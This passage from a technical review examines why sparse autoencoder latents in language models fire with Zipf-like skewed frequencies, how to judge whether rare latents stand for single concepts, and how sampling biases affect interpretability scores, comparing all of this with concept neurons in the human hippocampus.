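A latent that responds to one word fires as often as the word appears. A dictionary of such latents would have a rank exponent of about 1 and a density exponent of about 2. Peter and Søgaard's rank exponents for Gemma 2 are close to 1, although the Gemma Scope ones are lower.

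Similar laws hold outside language, so the match with words doesn't prove that words are the source of the skew. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites a study that found Zipf-like frequencies in the units that image-compression models learn. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, the rank exponents for image latents were all above the usual value for words, so latents can be at least as unequal without any text.

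Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether unequal firing helps an SAE. The starting point was a set of existing SAEs whose latent frequencies fitted a modified Zipf curve:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+q)^s}$$

Here $i$ is the latent's rank, and $q$ flattens the curve for the most common latents. For activations of the size used in the language model GPT-2, $s$ was about 1.0 and $q$ about 6.8, compared with 1 and 2.7 for written English. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the curve predicted, as in Peter and Søgaard's SAEs. Ayonrinde suggests counting firings over 100 million tokens for such fits. If this curve comes from a count of that size, a small sample is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

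Ayonrinde then trained SAEs in which each latent had a quota of tokens in every batch. In one version all the quotas were equal, and in the other they followed the Zipf curve. Ayonrinde replaced GPT-2's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text the model kept. The Zipf version scored more than 10 percentage points higher.

Equal quotas do badly because they force the latent for a rare thing to fire mostly on tokens where that thing is absent. With batches of 1,536 tokens and 0.8% of latents active on average, every latent must fire on about 12 tokens per batch, but a thing that appears once in 10,000 tokens is present in only about one batch in seven. The experiment therefore supports unequal frequencies over equal ones. It doesn't show that a Zipf curve is better than a lognormal or any other skewed curve, because Ayonrinde compared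 the Zipf curve only with equal quotas.

Ayonrinde offers two explanations for the Zipf-like curve. One is that features may be the units of meaning in a language model, as words are in sentences, and so have similarly unequal frequencies. Ayonrinde also speculates that latents that happen to be very active early in training receive more updates, become more useful and fire more, while rarely active latents receive few updates and may eventually die. This second explanation resembles Magyar's.

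Researchers could test this by training several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights and pairing latents that point in nearly the same direction. If frequency depends on what a latent represents, the paired latents should fire about equally often. If an early advantage matters, their frequencies should differ, and a latent's activity at the start of training should predict its final frequency. Measuring that early activity would be like recording neurons during sleep before the rats see the track.

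### Common features first, or one feature many times

An SAE can also change the distribution by how it divides its latents among features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature in a language model occurs with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\theta)}$$

They call the parameter $\alpha$, but it is $\theta$ here because $\alpha$ already stands for the density exponent. If every feature is either present or absent, the $N$ latents represent the $N$ most common features, so the latents' rank exponent is also $1+\theta$.

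Continuous features, such as a position on a circle, can use more than one latent. Suppose the loss from a feature falls as $n^{-\eta}$ when it has $n$ latents. The total loss is smallest when one more latent would help every feature equally, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\eta)}$$

If these latents divide the feature's occurrences evenly, each fires with a frequency proportional to

$$\frac{p_i}{n_i} \propto p_i^{\eta/(1+\eta)}$$

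With $\eta = 0.4$, a feature 1,000 times as common as another gets about 140 times as many latents, and each of them fires only about 7 times as often as each of the rarer feature's latents.

This changes the density exponent. Counting the latents at each frequency gives

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{\eta-\theta}{\eta(1+\theta)}$$

When $\eta$ is very large, extra latents bring almost no benefit, and the formula reduces to the usual conversion, $1 + 1/(1+\theta)$. When $\eta$ is smaller than $\theta$, the density exponent falls below 1. For example, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.4$ give 0.83, the same as Magyar's one-neuron fit for the hippocampus. An SAE could therefore match the neural exponent by splitting common features into many latents and missing rarer ones. Such a match would reflect a fault in the dictionary and would not be evidence of shared coding principles.

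In the extreme case that Michaud and colleagues simulated, about 97 million of the 100 million latents covered a single common feature. If that feature occurred on one token in ten and the latents shared it evenly, each would fire about once in a billion tokens. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 90% of these latents would appear dead.

How far real SAEs go in this direction depends on $\theta$ and $\eta$, and neither is known. Based on how quickly language models improve with size, $\theta$ might be between 0.07 and 0.34, but Michaud and colleagues call this estimate highly speculative. To study $\eta$, they trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\eta$ was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. By their formula, with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\theta = 0.5$, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features.

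The result changed when the points could also lie at different distances from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength. The loss then stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and regard it as probably the strongest argument against runaway splitting. Some language models contain continuous features, but experiments on artificial shapes can't show how many latents real SAEs use for them.

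Training a wider dictionary would help distinguish the two patterns. If an SAE adds features in order of frequency, the existing latents should keep their frequencies and the new latents should fire less often than they do. If it splits a continuous feature, each latent for that feature should fire less often, but the share of tokens on which at least one fires should stay about the same.

### Language models with random weights

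If the skew comes from the text, it should also appear in a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one variant, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a second, they randomized the weights but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time.

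The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and kept 32 latents active per token. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that had activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random weights were similar, while the noise control scored close to chance.

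Latents from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. One fired on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches or running shoes, and another fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, but this variety didn't increase with depth in the random models.

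Heap and colleagues report interpretability scores, reconstruction quality and how widely each latent's activity is spread across tokens. Their main results don't include the distribution of firing frequencies, so they don't show whether random models produce the same skew. Some skew is likely, because a random network still gives each token a consistent starting vector, and a latent that responds only to one token would fire as often as that token appears.

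Counting firings in the same SAEs would settle the question. For a given model, every variant has the same number of latents and the same number active per token, so the average firing frequency is the same and only the shape of the distribution can differ. If the trained and random histograms matched, the skew would not depend on what the language model had learned. The noise control would then help show whether the skew came from the text, since noise removes the identity of the words. Any skew that remained would have to come from the network or the SAE. The network may well contribute, because when Heap and colleagues passed structureless noise through a random two-layer network in a small experiment, the output was easier to represent sparsely than the noise.

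### Synthetic data with known frequencies

With artificial data, researchers can compare how often a latent fires with how often the feature it is supposed to represent does. The standard version of *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Their firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4 and follow a rank law with an exponent of 0.5. The designers chose this skew, so it is not evidence about language models. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is also active.

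The SAEs in the benchmark had 4,096 latents and were trained on 200 million samples. Each latent was scored on *precision*, the share of its firings for which the matching feature was present, and *recall*, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fired. The best type of SAE had an F1 score, which combines the two, of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974.

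The benchmark reports these scores and the number of dead latents, but not the distribution of latent frequencies. The scores are still relevant, because they determine how a latent's frequency compares with its feature's:

$$\frac{\text{latent frequency}}{\text{feature frequency}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, so the latents fired more often relative to their features. The SAE's exponent still matches the true one if the ratio of latent firing rate to feature firing rate is the same for common and rare features, but not if the ratio varies with feature frequency. The published averages don't show whether it varies.

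When only 15 latents were active per sample, some SAEs had many latents that counted as dead but still fired occasionally. The rarest feature in the data should appear about 500 times in a million samples, so latents that almost never fire can't be tracking any feature properly. SAE training can therefore produce latents that fire far less often than any feature in the data. Bricken and colleagues suspected something similar about the ultralow density cluster.

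The software can also give every feature the same firing probability, which would make a cleaner test. With 34 features active on average, that probability would be about 0.0021. A researcher could turn off the hierarchy and the correlations between features, and train an SAE with one latent per feature. In a million samples, chance alone would make the measured frequencies vary by about 2%, so any larger spread would come from the SAE. The benchmark's published test of firing probabilities instead multiplies them all by the same factor, which keeps their relative sizes the same.

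### Predictions for each cause

Researchers can retrain an SAE after changing one thing at a time, but they can't give a patient a different past or set of neurons. The table covers the causes proposed for latents, along with the possibility that some latents respond to more things than others, as neurons do. The corpus change makes every concept equally common.

| Possible cause of the skew | Equalise concepts in the corpus | Add latents to the dictionary | Randomise the language model's weights |
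|---|---|---|---|
| Some things are more common in text | Most of the skew disappears | Existing latents keep their frequencies, and rarer ones appear | Skew remains, following the frequencies of single tokens |
| Some latents respond to more things | Skew remains | Broad latents may split into narrower ones | Skew shrinks if the breadth was learned |
| Many latents share one continuous feature | Those latents still fire less often than the feature occurs | Each fires less often, but their combined coverage stays the same | The group breaks up if the model had learned the feature |
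| Some latents gain an early advantage in SAE training | Skew remains, and matched latents differ between training runs | More latents may fall behind and become rare or dead | Skew remains |

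## Judging whether a rarely firing feature stands for one concept

A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 can't be responding reliably to commas, or to anything else that common. Rare firing therefore limits which concepts a latent or a neuron could stand for, and if there are few candidates, it might well stand for only one. The strength of this argument depends on how many candidate concepts there are.

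### How many concepts a neuron could have

Magyar and Collins put the argument into a formula. Suppose a person has $N$ concepts, $A$ of them are active at any moment, and a neuron responds to $c$ of them. If $A$ and $c$ are both small compared with $N$, the neuron's response probability is about

$$p \approx \frac{A\,c}{N}$$

Waydo and colleagues used an estimate that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. In the two-group model, most hippocampal units have a response probability of about 0.001. Multiplying the two, and assuming one concept is active at a time, each of these units would respond to 10 to 30 objects. The same calculation gave the older estimate of 50 to 150 objects per unit.

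Magyar and Collins consider 10,000 to 30,000 concepts much too low. Adults know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures seen in a single day. They also count individual memories as concepts, which raises the total to hundreds of thousands or millions. After allowing for units that contain two neurons, they estimate that most neurons have a response probability of 0.0006. With a million concepts, $A \times c$ is then 600, so a neuron might respond to 600 concepts if one is active at a time, or to 30 if 20 are active. They expect several to be active at once, because a picture of Jennifer Aniston can also bring back memories of her television series.

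The answer also depends on which fit to the hippocampal data is right. The table assumes one active concept at a time.

| Hippocampal neurons | Response probability | Concepts per neuron, out of 10,000 | Out of 30,000 | Out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active group, two-group model | 0.026 | 260 | 780 | 26,000 |
| Quiet majority, two-group model | 0.001 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Median neuron, beta model, one neuron per unit | 0.00016 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 160 |
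| Median neuron, beta model, some units with two | 0.000017 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 17 |

The response counts don't distinguish between these fits, so a typical neuron could represent hundreds of concepts or none. Magyar and Collins do rule out the simplest local code, in which each neuron represents one concept and only one concept is active at a time. With a million concepts, a neuron in that code would respond with a probability of one in a million.

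They prefer the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's idea that a small set of cells jointly marks each concept, with no cell in the set representing any particular property of it. One cell can belong to the sets for many unrelated concepts, but in a session with a hundred pictures it would look much like a cell that marks only one concept.

### The same formula for latents

For a latent, $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, $N$ is the number of concepts the language model represents, and $A$ is the number present on a typical token. The formula then assumes that all concepts are equally common and that a latent fires exactly when one of its concepts is present. Concepts in ordinary text are far from equally common, so the result is at best an average over the dictionary.

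Suppose also that each concept activates exactly one latent. An SAE with $M$ latents, of which $k$ are active per token, then represents $A = k$ concepts at a time. Its average firing frequency is $k/M$, so the average number of concepts per latent is

$$c = \frac{pN}{A} = \frac{k}{M}\cdot\frac{N}{k} = \frac{N}{M}$$

The number of latents active at a time doesn't affect how many concepts each latent has to cover. If a language model had a million concepts, each latent in an SAE with 32,768 latents would have to cover about 30 of them on average, whether 50 or 100 latents were active. Halving the number of active latents would make latents fire half as often on average without making them stand for fewer concepts.

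A real SAE could instead leave out most of the concepts and have each latent represent only one. The average firing frequency would be the same in both cases.

### Why a sparse unit can have several meanings

Training can also favour units that mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features. The loss in this example is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over inputs.

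If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss there. For the other three quarters of inputs, it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

A neuron that responds to two of the four features fires half the time, so it isn't sparse. But mixing features also lowers the loss when neurons are sparse. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common features and 100 neurons, and exactly one neuron fires for each input. If 99 neurons respond to one feature each and the last responds to the other 901, the loss is $0.901 \ln 901 \approx 6.1$. If every neuron responds to ten features, the loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and each neuron fires on only 1% of inputs but has ten unrelated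 meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

SAEs minimise squared error, which changes the result. The four features can be represented as perpendicular arrows of length 1 and reconstructed with a single on-off latent and a constant. If the latent fires only for A, it reconstructs A exactly, while B, C and D each have a squared error of 2/3, so the average is 0.5. If it fires for A and B, every feature has an error of 0.5, so the average is the same. If A's arrow is twice as long as the others, the average error is 0.5 when the latent fires only for A and 0.875 when it fires for A and B. Minimising squared error therefore favours separate latents for strong features, but separate and mixed latents give the same error when features are equally strong and equally common.

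Rare firing can even be evidence against a clear meaning. In the 2023 SAEs, the latents in the ultralow density cluster fired least often, and almost none of them were interpretable.

### Testing the Arabic-script latent

Better evidence comes from comparing a latent's activity with the concept it supposedly represents. Bricken and colleagues checked *specificity* (whether the concept is usually present when the latent fires) and *sensitivity* (whether the latent usually fires when the concept is present). They also changed the latent's value to see whether the model's output changed as expected.

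Arabic tokens make up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script latent fires. If it fired just as rarely but at random, they would make up only 0.13%. This 600-fold difference is the evidence for the latent's meaning, and it doesn't depend on how rarely the latent fires.

With that specificity, the latent would have a frequency of 0.16% if it fired on every Arabic token. At a frequency of 0.08%, it would miss half of them. So among latents that are equally specific to Arabic, the one that fires least often misses the most Arabic tokens.

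This latent doesn't fire on all Arabic text. In a random sample, it stayed off for five instances of the prefix "al-", meaning "the", and a second Arabic latent fired on exactly those five. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent usually fires only on the last one, and a third latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the main latent's activity correlated at 0.74 with a measure of whether the text was in Arabic script.

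The causal tests were consistent with this interpretation. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The latent lowered the probability only of punctuation marks that other scripts also use. These effects are independent evidence because the SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effect on the output. Such evidence is needed because SAEs trained on language models with random weights also produce latents that respond to consistent, easily described inputs.

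Bricken and colleagues then trained an SAE on a second language model, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights. The activity of one latent in the new SAE had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original latent. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

They chose examples like this one because they were easy to check. A simple rule can identify Arabic characters, but not text about fantasy games, which another latent seemed to represent. Even simple rules are sometimes wrong. Their rule for DNA missed sequences with spaces or punctuation, so the DNA latent sometimes appeared wrong when it was right.

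### Selective neurons and invariant neurons

For neurons, the closest equivalent to these tests is showing the same concept in another form. In the sleep study by Niediek and colleagues, "selective" units were those that responded to exactly one picture. The share of these units that also responded to the written name varied widely between brain regions.

| Region | Selective units | Also responded to the name | Share |
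|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 | 12% |
| Total | 314 | 86 | 27% |

A response to just one picture is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept, especially in the parahippocampal cortex. It is also weak evidence that the neuron represents only one concept, because each patient saw at most 12 pictures in these sessions. If a neuron responded to 30 concepts out of 10,000, it would have only about a 3% chance of responding to at least one of the other 11 pictures.

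The patients later recalled a story about the pictures, which gave another test of meaning. In the five seconds before each picture reappeared, selective neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the patient was recalling the neuron's preferred item, but neurons in the parahippocampal cortex didn't. In the hippocampus, the effect was larger for concept cells than for selective neurons in general, so the written-name test picks out neurons that also differ in other ways.

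None of this identifies the concept. The Jennifer Aniston neuron later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series. Magyar and Collins suggest that such a neuron might represent a memory of the series, which a picture or the name of either actress could bring back. If so, it would pass the invariance test for Aniston without representing her. The recordings also can't show what the neuron causes, because the researchers didn't switch it on or off.

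### Concepts or similar-looking faces

Some neurons that seem to represent people may instead represent what faces look like. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. Of these, 155 responded selectively to particular celebrities. Among those 155, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, with an average of about 2.5.

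They then used a face-recognition network to arrange the photographs on a map, with similar-looking faces close together. The map used no data from the patients' brains. For 42 of the 102 neurons that responded to several celebrities, all of those celebrities were in a single region of the map. Their faces share a combination of features such as skin tone and eye shape, but such a neuron might look polysemantic to someone who saw only a list of the celebrities' names.

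The regions also predicted responses to strangers' faces. Of the mapped neurons, 26 had regions that contained faces from a second set, all unfamiliar to the patients. On average, these neurons fired more for the unfamiliar faces inside their regions than for those outside. In a further experiment with computer-generated faces, 61 of 658 neurons were tuned to a region, even though the faces didn't belong to real people the patients could have known about.

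Some of the 155 celebrity neurons may not be selective, because the first test was a difference in firing at the 5% significance level, which about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass by chance. The patients' ratings of how similar two celebrities looked also correlated, at about 0.40, with their ratings of how closely they associated the two, which makes it hard to separate looks from association as explanations for the firing.

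Cao and colleagues suggest that visually tuned neurons are an intermediate step towards conceptual ones, and they don't conclude that concept cells are an illusion. Among the neurons they classified on both measures, 16 fitted visual similarity only, 6 fitted conceptual association only, 21 fitted both and 19 fitted neither. Neurons tuned to a group of similar-looking faces responded about 264 milliseconds after a picture appeared, compared with 387 for neurons that linked associated people and 438 for neurons that responded to a single celebrity.

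Their result still makes a small set of pictures harder to interpret. A neuron tuned to a small region of faces could respond to all ten photographs of one celebrity and to none of the other 49 people because nobody else in the set looked similar. Showing the celebrity's written name would help distinguish this neuron from one that represents the person, since a written name doesn't show skin tone or eye shape.

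### Latents that fire often

Rare firing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to have a clear meaning. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and tested whether these latents come from the language model or from SAE training.

Researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions its dense latents covered from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. They trained a comparison SAE after removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents instead. The first new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original or the comparison SAE, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

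The test shows that something in the activations produces dense latents, because new ones should have appeared in other directions if they were an accident of training. It doesn't show that each dense latent is a separate unit, because removing all their directions together would have the same result even if the latents divided those directions up arbitrarily.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent can't have a negative value, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues scored each pair by multiplying the similarity of the two encoder directions by the similarity of the two decoder directions, which gives 1 for a perfectly opposite pair. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens belonged to a pair that scored above 0.9. Such a pair appears in a histogram of firing frequencies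 as two very active latents, although they may represent a single quantity.

Sun and colleagues identified six types:

| Type | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next; some control how confident the prediction is |
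| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most |

It makes sense that position latents fire often, because predicting a full stop always requires information about position in the sentence. Context-binding latents are harder to judge. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

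Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other and letting the model continue the text. A second language model judged which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the casino pair, it found about 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. The latents seem to have a definite effect within a text but no fixed meaning across texts. The researchers can't rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to describe.

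The paper explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. The latents may also span the right directions together without individually matching the quantities that the model uses.

### Latents that miss part of their concept

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show which texts about the same concept fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples that activated a latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

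They applied this to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor examples from the language model don't seem to be the main reason for these failures. When people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with the original examples, they rated 79% indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

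Sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06), which suggests that rarity doesn't predict how completely a latent covers its concept. But Tian and colleagues included only latents that supplied at least 15 examples in two million tokens, or about one per 133,000, so the result is weak evidence about the rarest latents. This cutoff and another filter together removed about 79% of the latents they sampled.

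Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for differences in firing frequency. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries, showed the same decline.

One known cause is *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept stays off when a more specific latent fires. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that learns one latent for India and another for Asia except India. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose Asia corresponds to an arrow of length 1, and text about India adds a second, perpendicular arrow of length 1. With one latent per arrow, both must fire with a value of 1,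 and the total penalty is $2\lambda$. If the India latent instead points along the sum of the two arrows, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the Asia latent stays off and the penalty falls to about $1.4\lambda$.

Absorption also makes the general latent rarer. If 1% of tokens concern Asia and 0.3% concern India, the Asia latent fires on only 0.7%. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes this from *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace a broad one and divide its cases with little overlap. Both produce rarer latents, but absorption leaves gaps in the general latent that you wouldn't expect from its description. The Arabic-script latent's failure on "al-" looks like such a gap.

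Researchers often measure absorption with the first letters of words because a word's first letter is easy to check. They train a simple classifier to detect, say, words that begin with S, and find the main latents for that letter. They then look for words where the classifier is right but the main latents stay off, and check whether another latent supplies the missing signal. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption only if all the main latents are essentially zero and another latent supplies at least 40% of the signal. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

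### Concepts that need several latents

Some concepts have no natural boundaries for dividing them into separate latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as temperatures, colours, years and days of the week. The activations for each concept formed a curved shape, or *manifold*, with similar values close together. Moving the activations gradually from one day's position to another changed the model's predictions gradually too, so the model appears to use the shape.

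They trained five types of SAE on one layer of the model. Most latents responded to one part of a manifold, although an SAE could in principle represent the whole manifold with a small, fixed group of latents whose values change from point to point. Among the latents that responded to years, some fired on years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. The SAEs also used more latents than the manifold required, with a lot of overlap between them.

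A latent for one part of such a shape could be rare, specific and easy to describe, yet capture only a fragment of what the model represents. How often it fired would depend on how finely the SAE divided the shape, as in Michaud and colleagues' account of how SAEs allocate latents. Bhalla and colleagues compare these latents to biological neurons that each respond to a limited range of some quantity. Similarly, each face neuron in Cao and colleagues' study responds to one region of the space of possible faces.

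Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several disappointing results with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same shape differently, so their latents won't match. Changing one latent can push the activations off the shape. They propose interpreting latents in groups, which they find by looking for latents that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard it as a workaround, because latents with mixed responses make the groups unreliable.

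### Latents that switch off in context

Even a latent with a clear meaning may not fire consistently when the context changes. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the latents for "shovel" active and turn on some others. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five suitable adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They recorded which latents were active on the noun itself, with and without the adjectives.

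Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and more switched off as the number of adjectives grew. TopK SAEs can't pass this test perfectly because they fix the number of active latents, so a new one can become active only if another switches off. But the researchers found similar losses in SAEs that don't fix this number.

Absorption, in which "yellow shovel" could activate a more specific latent instead, doesn't seem to be the main cause of the losses, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, didn't lose noticeably fewer latents. Interference between latents that point in similar directions also seems too weak to account for the losses. In the middle layers, up to about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may have already used the information and stopped representing it. On the noun itself, most of these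 previously active latents were close to zero, which suggests that their signal had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

Bolik and colleagues also compared sets of active latents with human judgements. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but such ratings had almost no relation to the overlap between the latents for "bird" and those for each species. The sets also sorted words into human categories no better than the model's ordinary activations did.

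This is evidence against treating the set of active latents as a list of the concepts in a text, and weaker evidence against treating an individual latent as one concept. The experiments cover only nouns with adjectives, and the model itself may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow". In artificial data with known features, sufficiently large SAEs mostly kept the original latents when a second feature appeared, so the instability isn't inevitable.

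### Whether discovery needs one concept per latent

SAEs have also done poorly in practical comparisons. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large evaluations. In the first, classifiers using SAE latents were no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly, across 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In the second, prompting and further training both worked better than SAEs for making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response to such results.

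Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all start with a known concept, for which researchers already have good tools. An SAE only approximates a model's activations, so it has less information for detecting that concept than the activations do. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one application, researchers used latents to find out what makes people click on news headlines, without listing the possibilities first.

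A latent doesn't have to match its concept exactly to help researchers form a hypothesis. Suppose a latent for surprise fires on only half of all surprising headlines. Researchers could still use it to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, then test this by having people rate the headlines for surprise. If the latent also fired on headlines about cats, the same test would show whether surprise or cats attracted the clicks.

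In Peng and colleagues' other main example, researchers have used latents and similar features to work out which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem. These explanations are harder to confirm because they concern what happens inside the model. Reading more text can't confirm them, so researchers need causal tests like those for the Arabic-script latent. If the concept lies on a manifold, they may have to change a whole group of latents together.

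## Finding and describing rare features

Researchers who use an SAE to discover unknown concepts must search thousands or millions of latents, and they find the ones that fire often far more easily than the rare ones. This happens whatever causes the skew in firing frequency, and the same problem affects recordings of neurons.

### Responsive units are not typical units

Magyar and Collins call the neurons reported as responsive an "extremely biased sample" of all neurons. Their two-group fit to the hippocampal data puts about 72 of the 1,194 units in an active group and the rest in a quiet majority. In a session of 97 pictures, an active unit has a 92% chance of responding at least once, compared with 9% for a quiet unit, so about 66 active units and 104 quiet ones should respond. The active group makes up 6% of all units but 39% of the responsive ones. The average probability of responding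 to a given picture is about 1.1% among responsive units and 0.25% among all units.

Researchers often pick latents in a similar way, by running a text through a language model and looking at which latents fire. Suppose a dictionary has 900 rare latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 and 100 common latents that each fire on one token in 100. If firings are independent, a text of 1,000 tokens activates nearly all the common latents but about nine of the rare ones. Rare latents therefore make up about 8% of the latents the researcher sees, although they are 90% of the dictionary.

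### Sampling by latent or by activation

Researchers can estimate how interpretable an SAE is by judging latents drawn at random from the dictionary, or by drawing firings at random and judging the latent behind each one. The second method selects latents in proportion to how often they fire. In the example dictionary, the 900 rare latents together produce 900 firings per 100,000 tokens, while the 100 common ones produce 100,000. The table gives the resulting scores under two assumptions about which latents have a clear meaning.

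| | Firings per 100,000 tokens | Clear meaning, if rare latents are clearer | Clear meaning, if common latents are clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 rare latents | 900 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 common latents | 100,000 | 40% | 80% |
| Score when sampling by latent | | 76% | 44% |
| Score when sampling by activation | | 40% | 80% |

The score by latent estimates how much of the dictionary people can understand, while the score by activation estimates how much of the activity on a typical token they can understand. The score by activation is more useful for explaining a particular output.

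The more reliable way to compute a score by latent is to divide the latents into frequency bands and sample from each band. In principle, one can also compute it from a sample of firings, weighting each sampled latent by one over its frequency. But in a sample of 1,000 firings from this dictionary, only about nine would come from rare latents, and those nine would carry 90% of the total weight.

Real SAEs differ in whether rare or common latents are easier to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The researchers first compared two groups of latents matched on firing frequency and found no difference between them, but the matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. They then sampled 50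 latents from each of three lower bands, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. This avoided the high-frequency band but left out the rarest fifth of the latents.

*From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in an SAE for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Latents that fired on more images tended to have clearer meanings. The scoring method may explain part of this, because each latent's score is based on its 20 most activating images. If a latent has a precise meaning but fires on only ten images, the other ten will be unrelated, and it will get a low score.

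The standard interpretability test in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, samples 1,000 latents that aren't dead, uses a language model to explain each one, and checks whether the explanation predicts which texts activate it. But it looks for examples in only 2 million tokens. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens has an 18% chance of firing in that sample, and the scoring step alone uses four activating texts. The test therefore provides little information about the rarest latents. Interpretability scores in *SAEBench* generally rise with dictionary size, but if the additional latents in a larger dictionary are rarer, the test also covers a smaller share of that dictionary.

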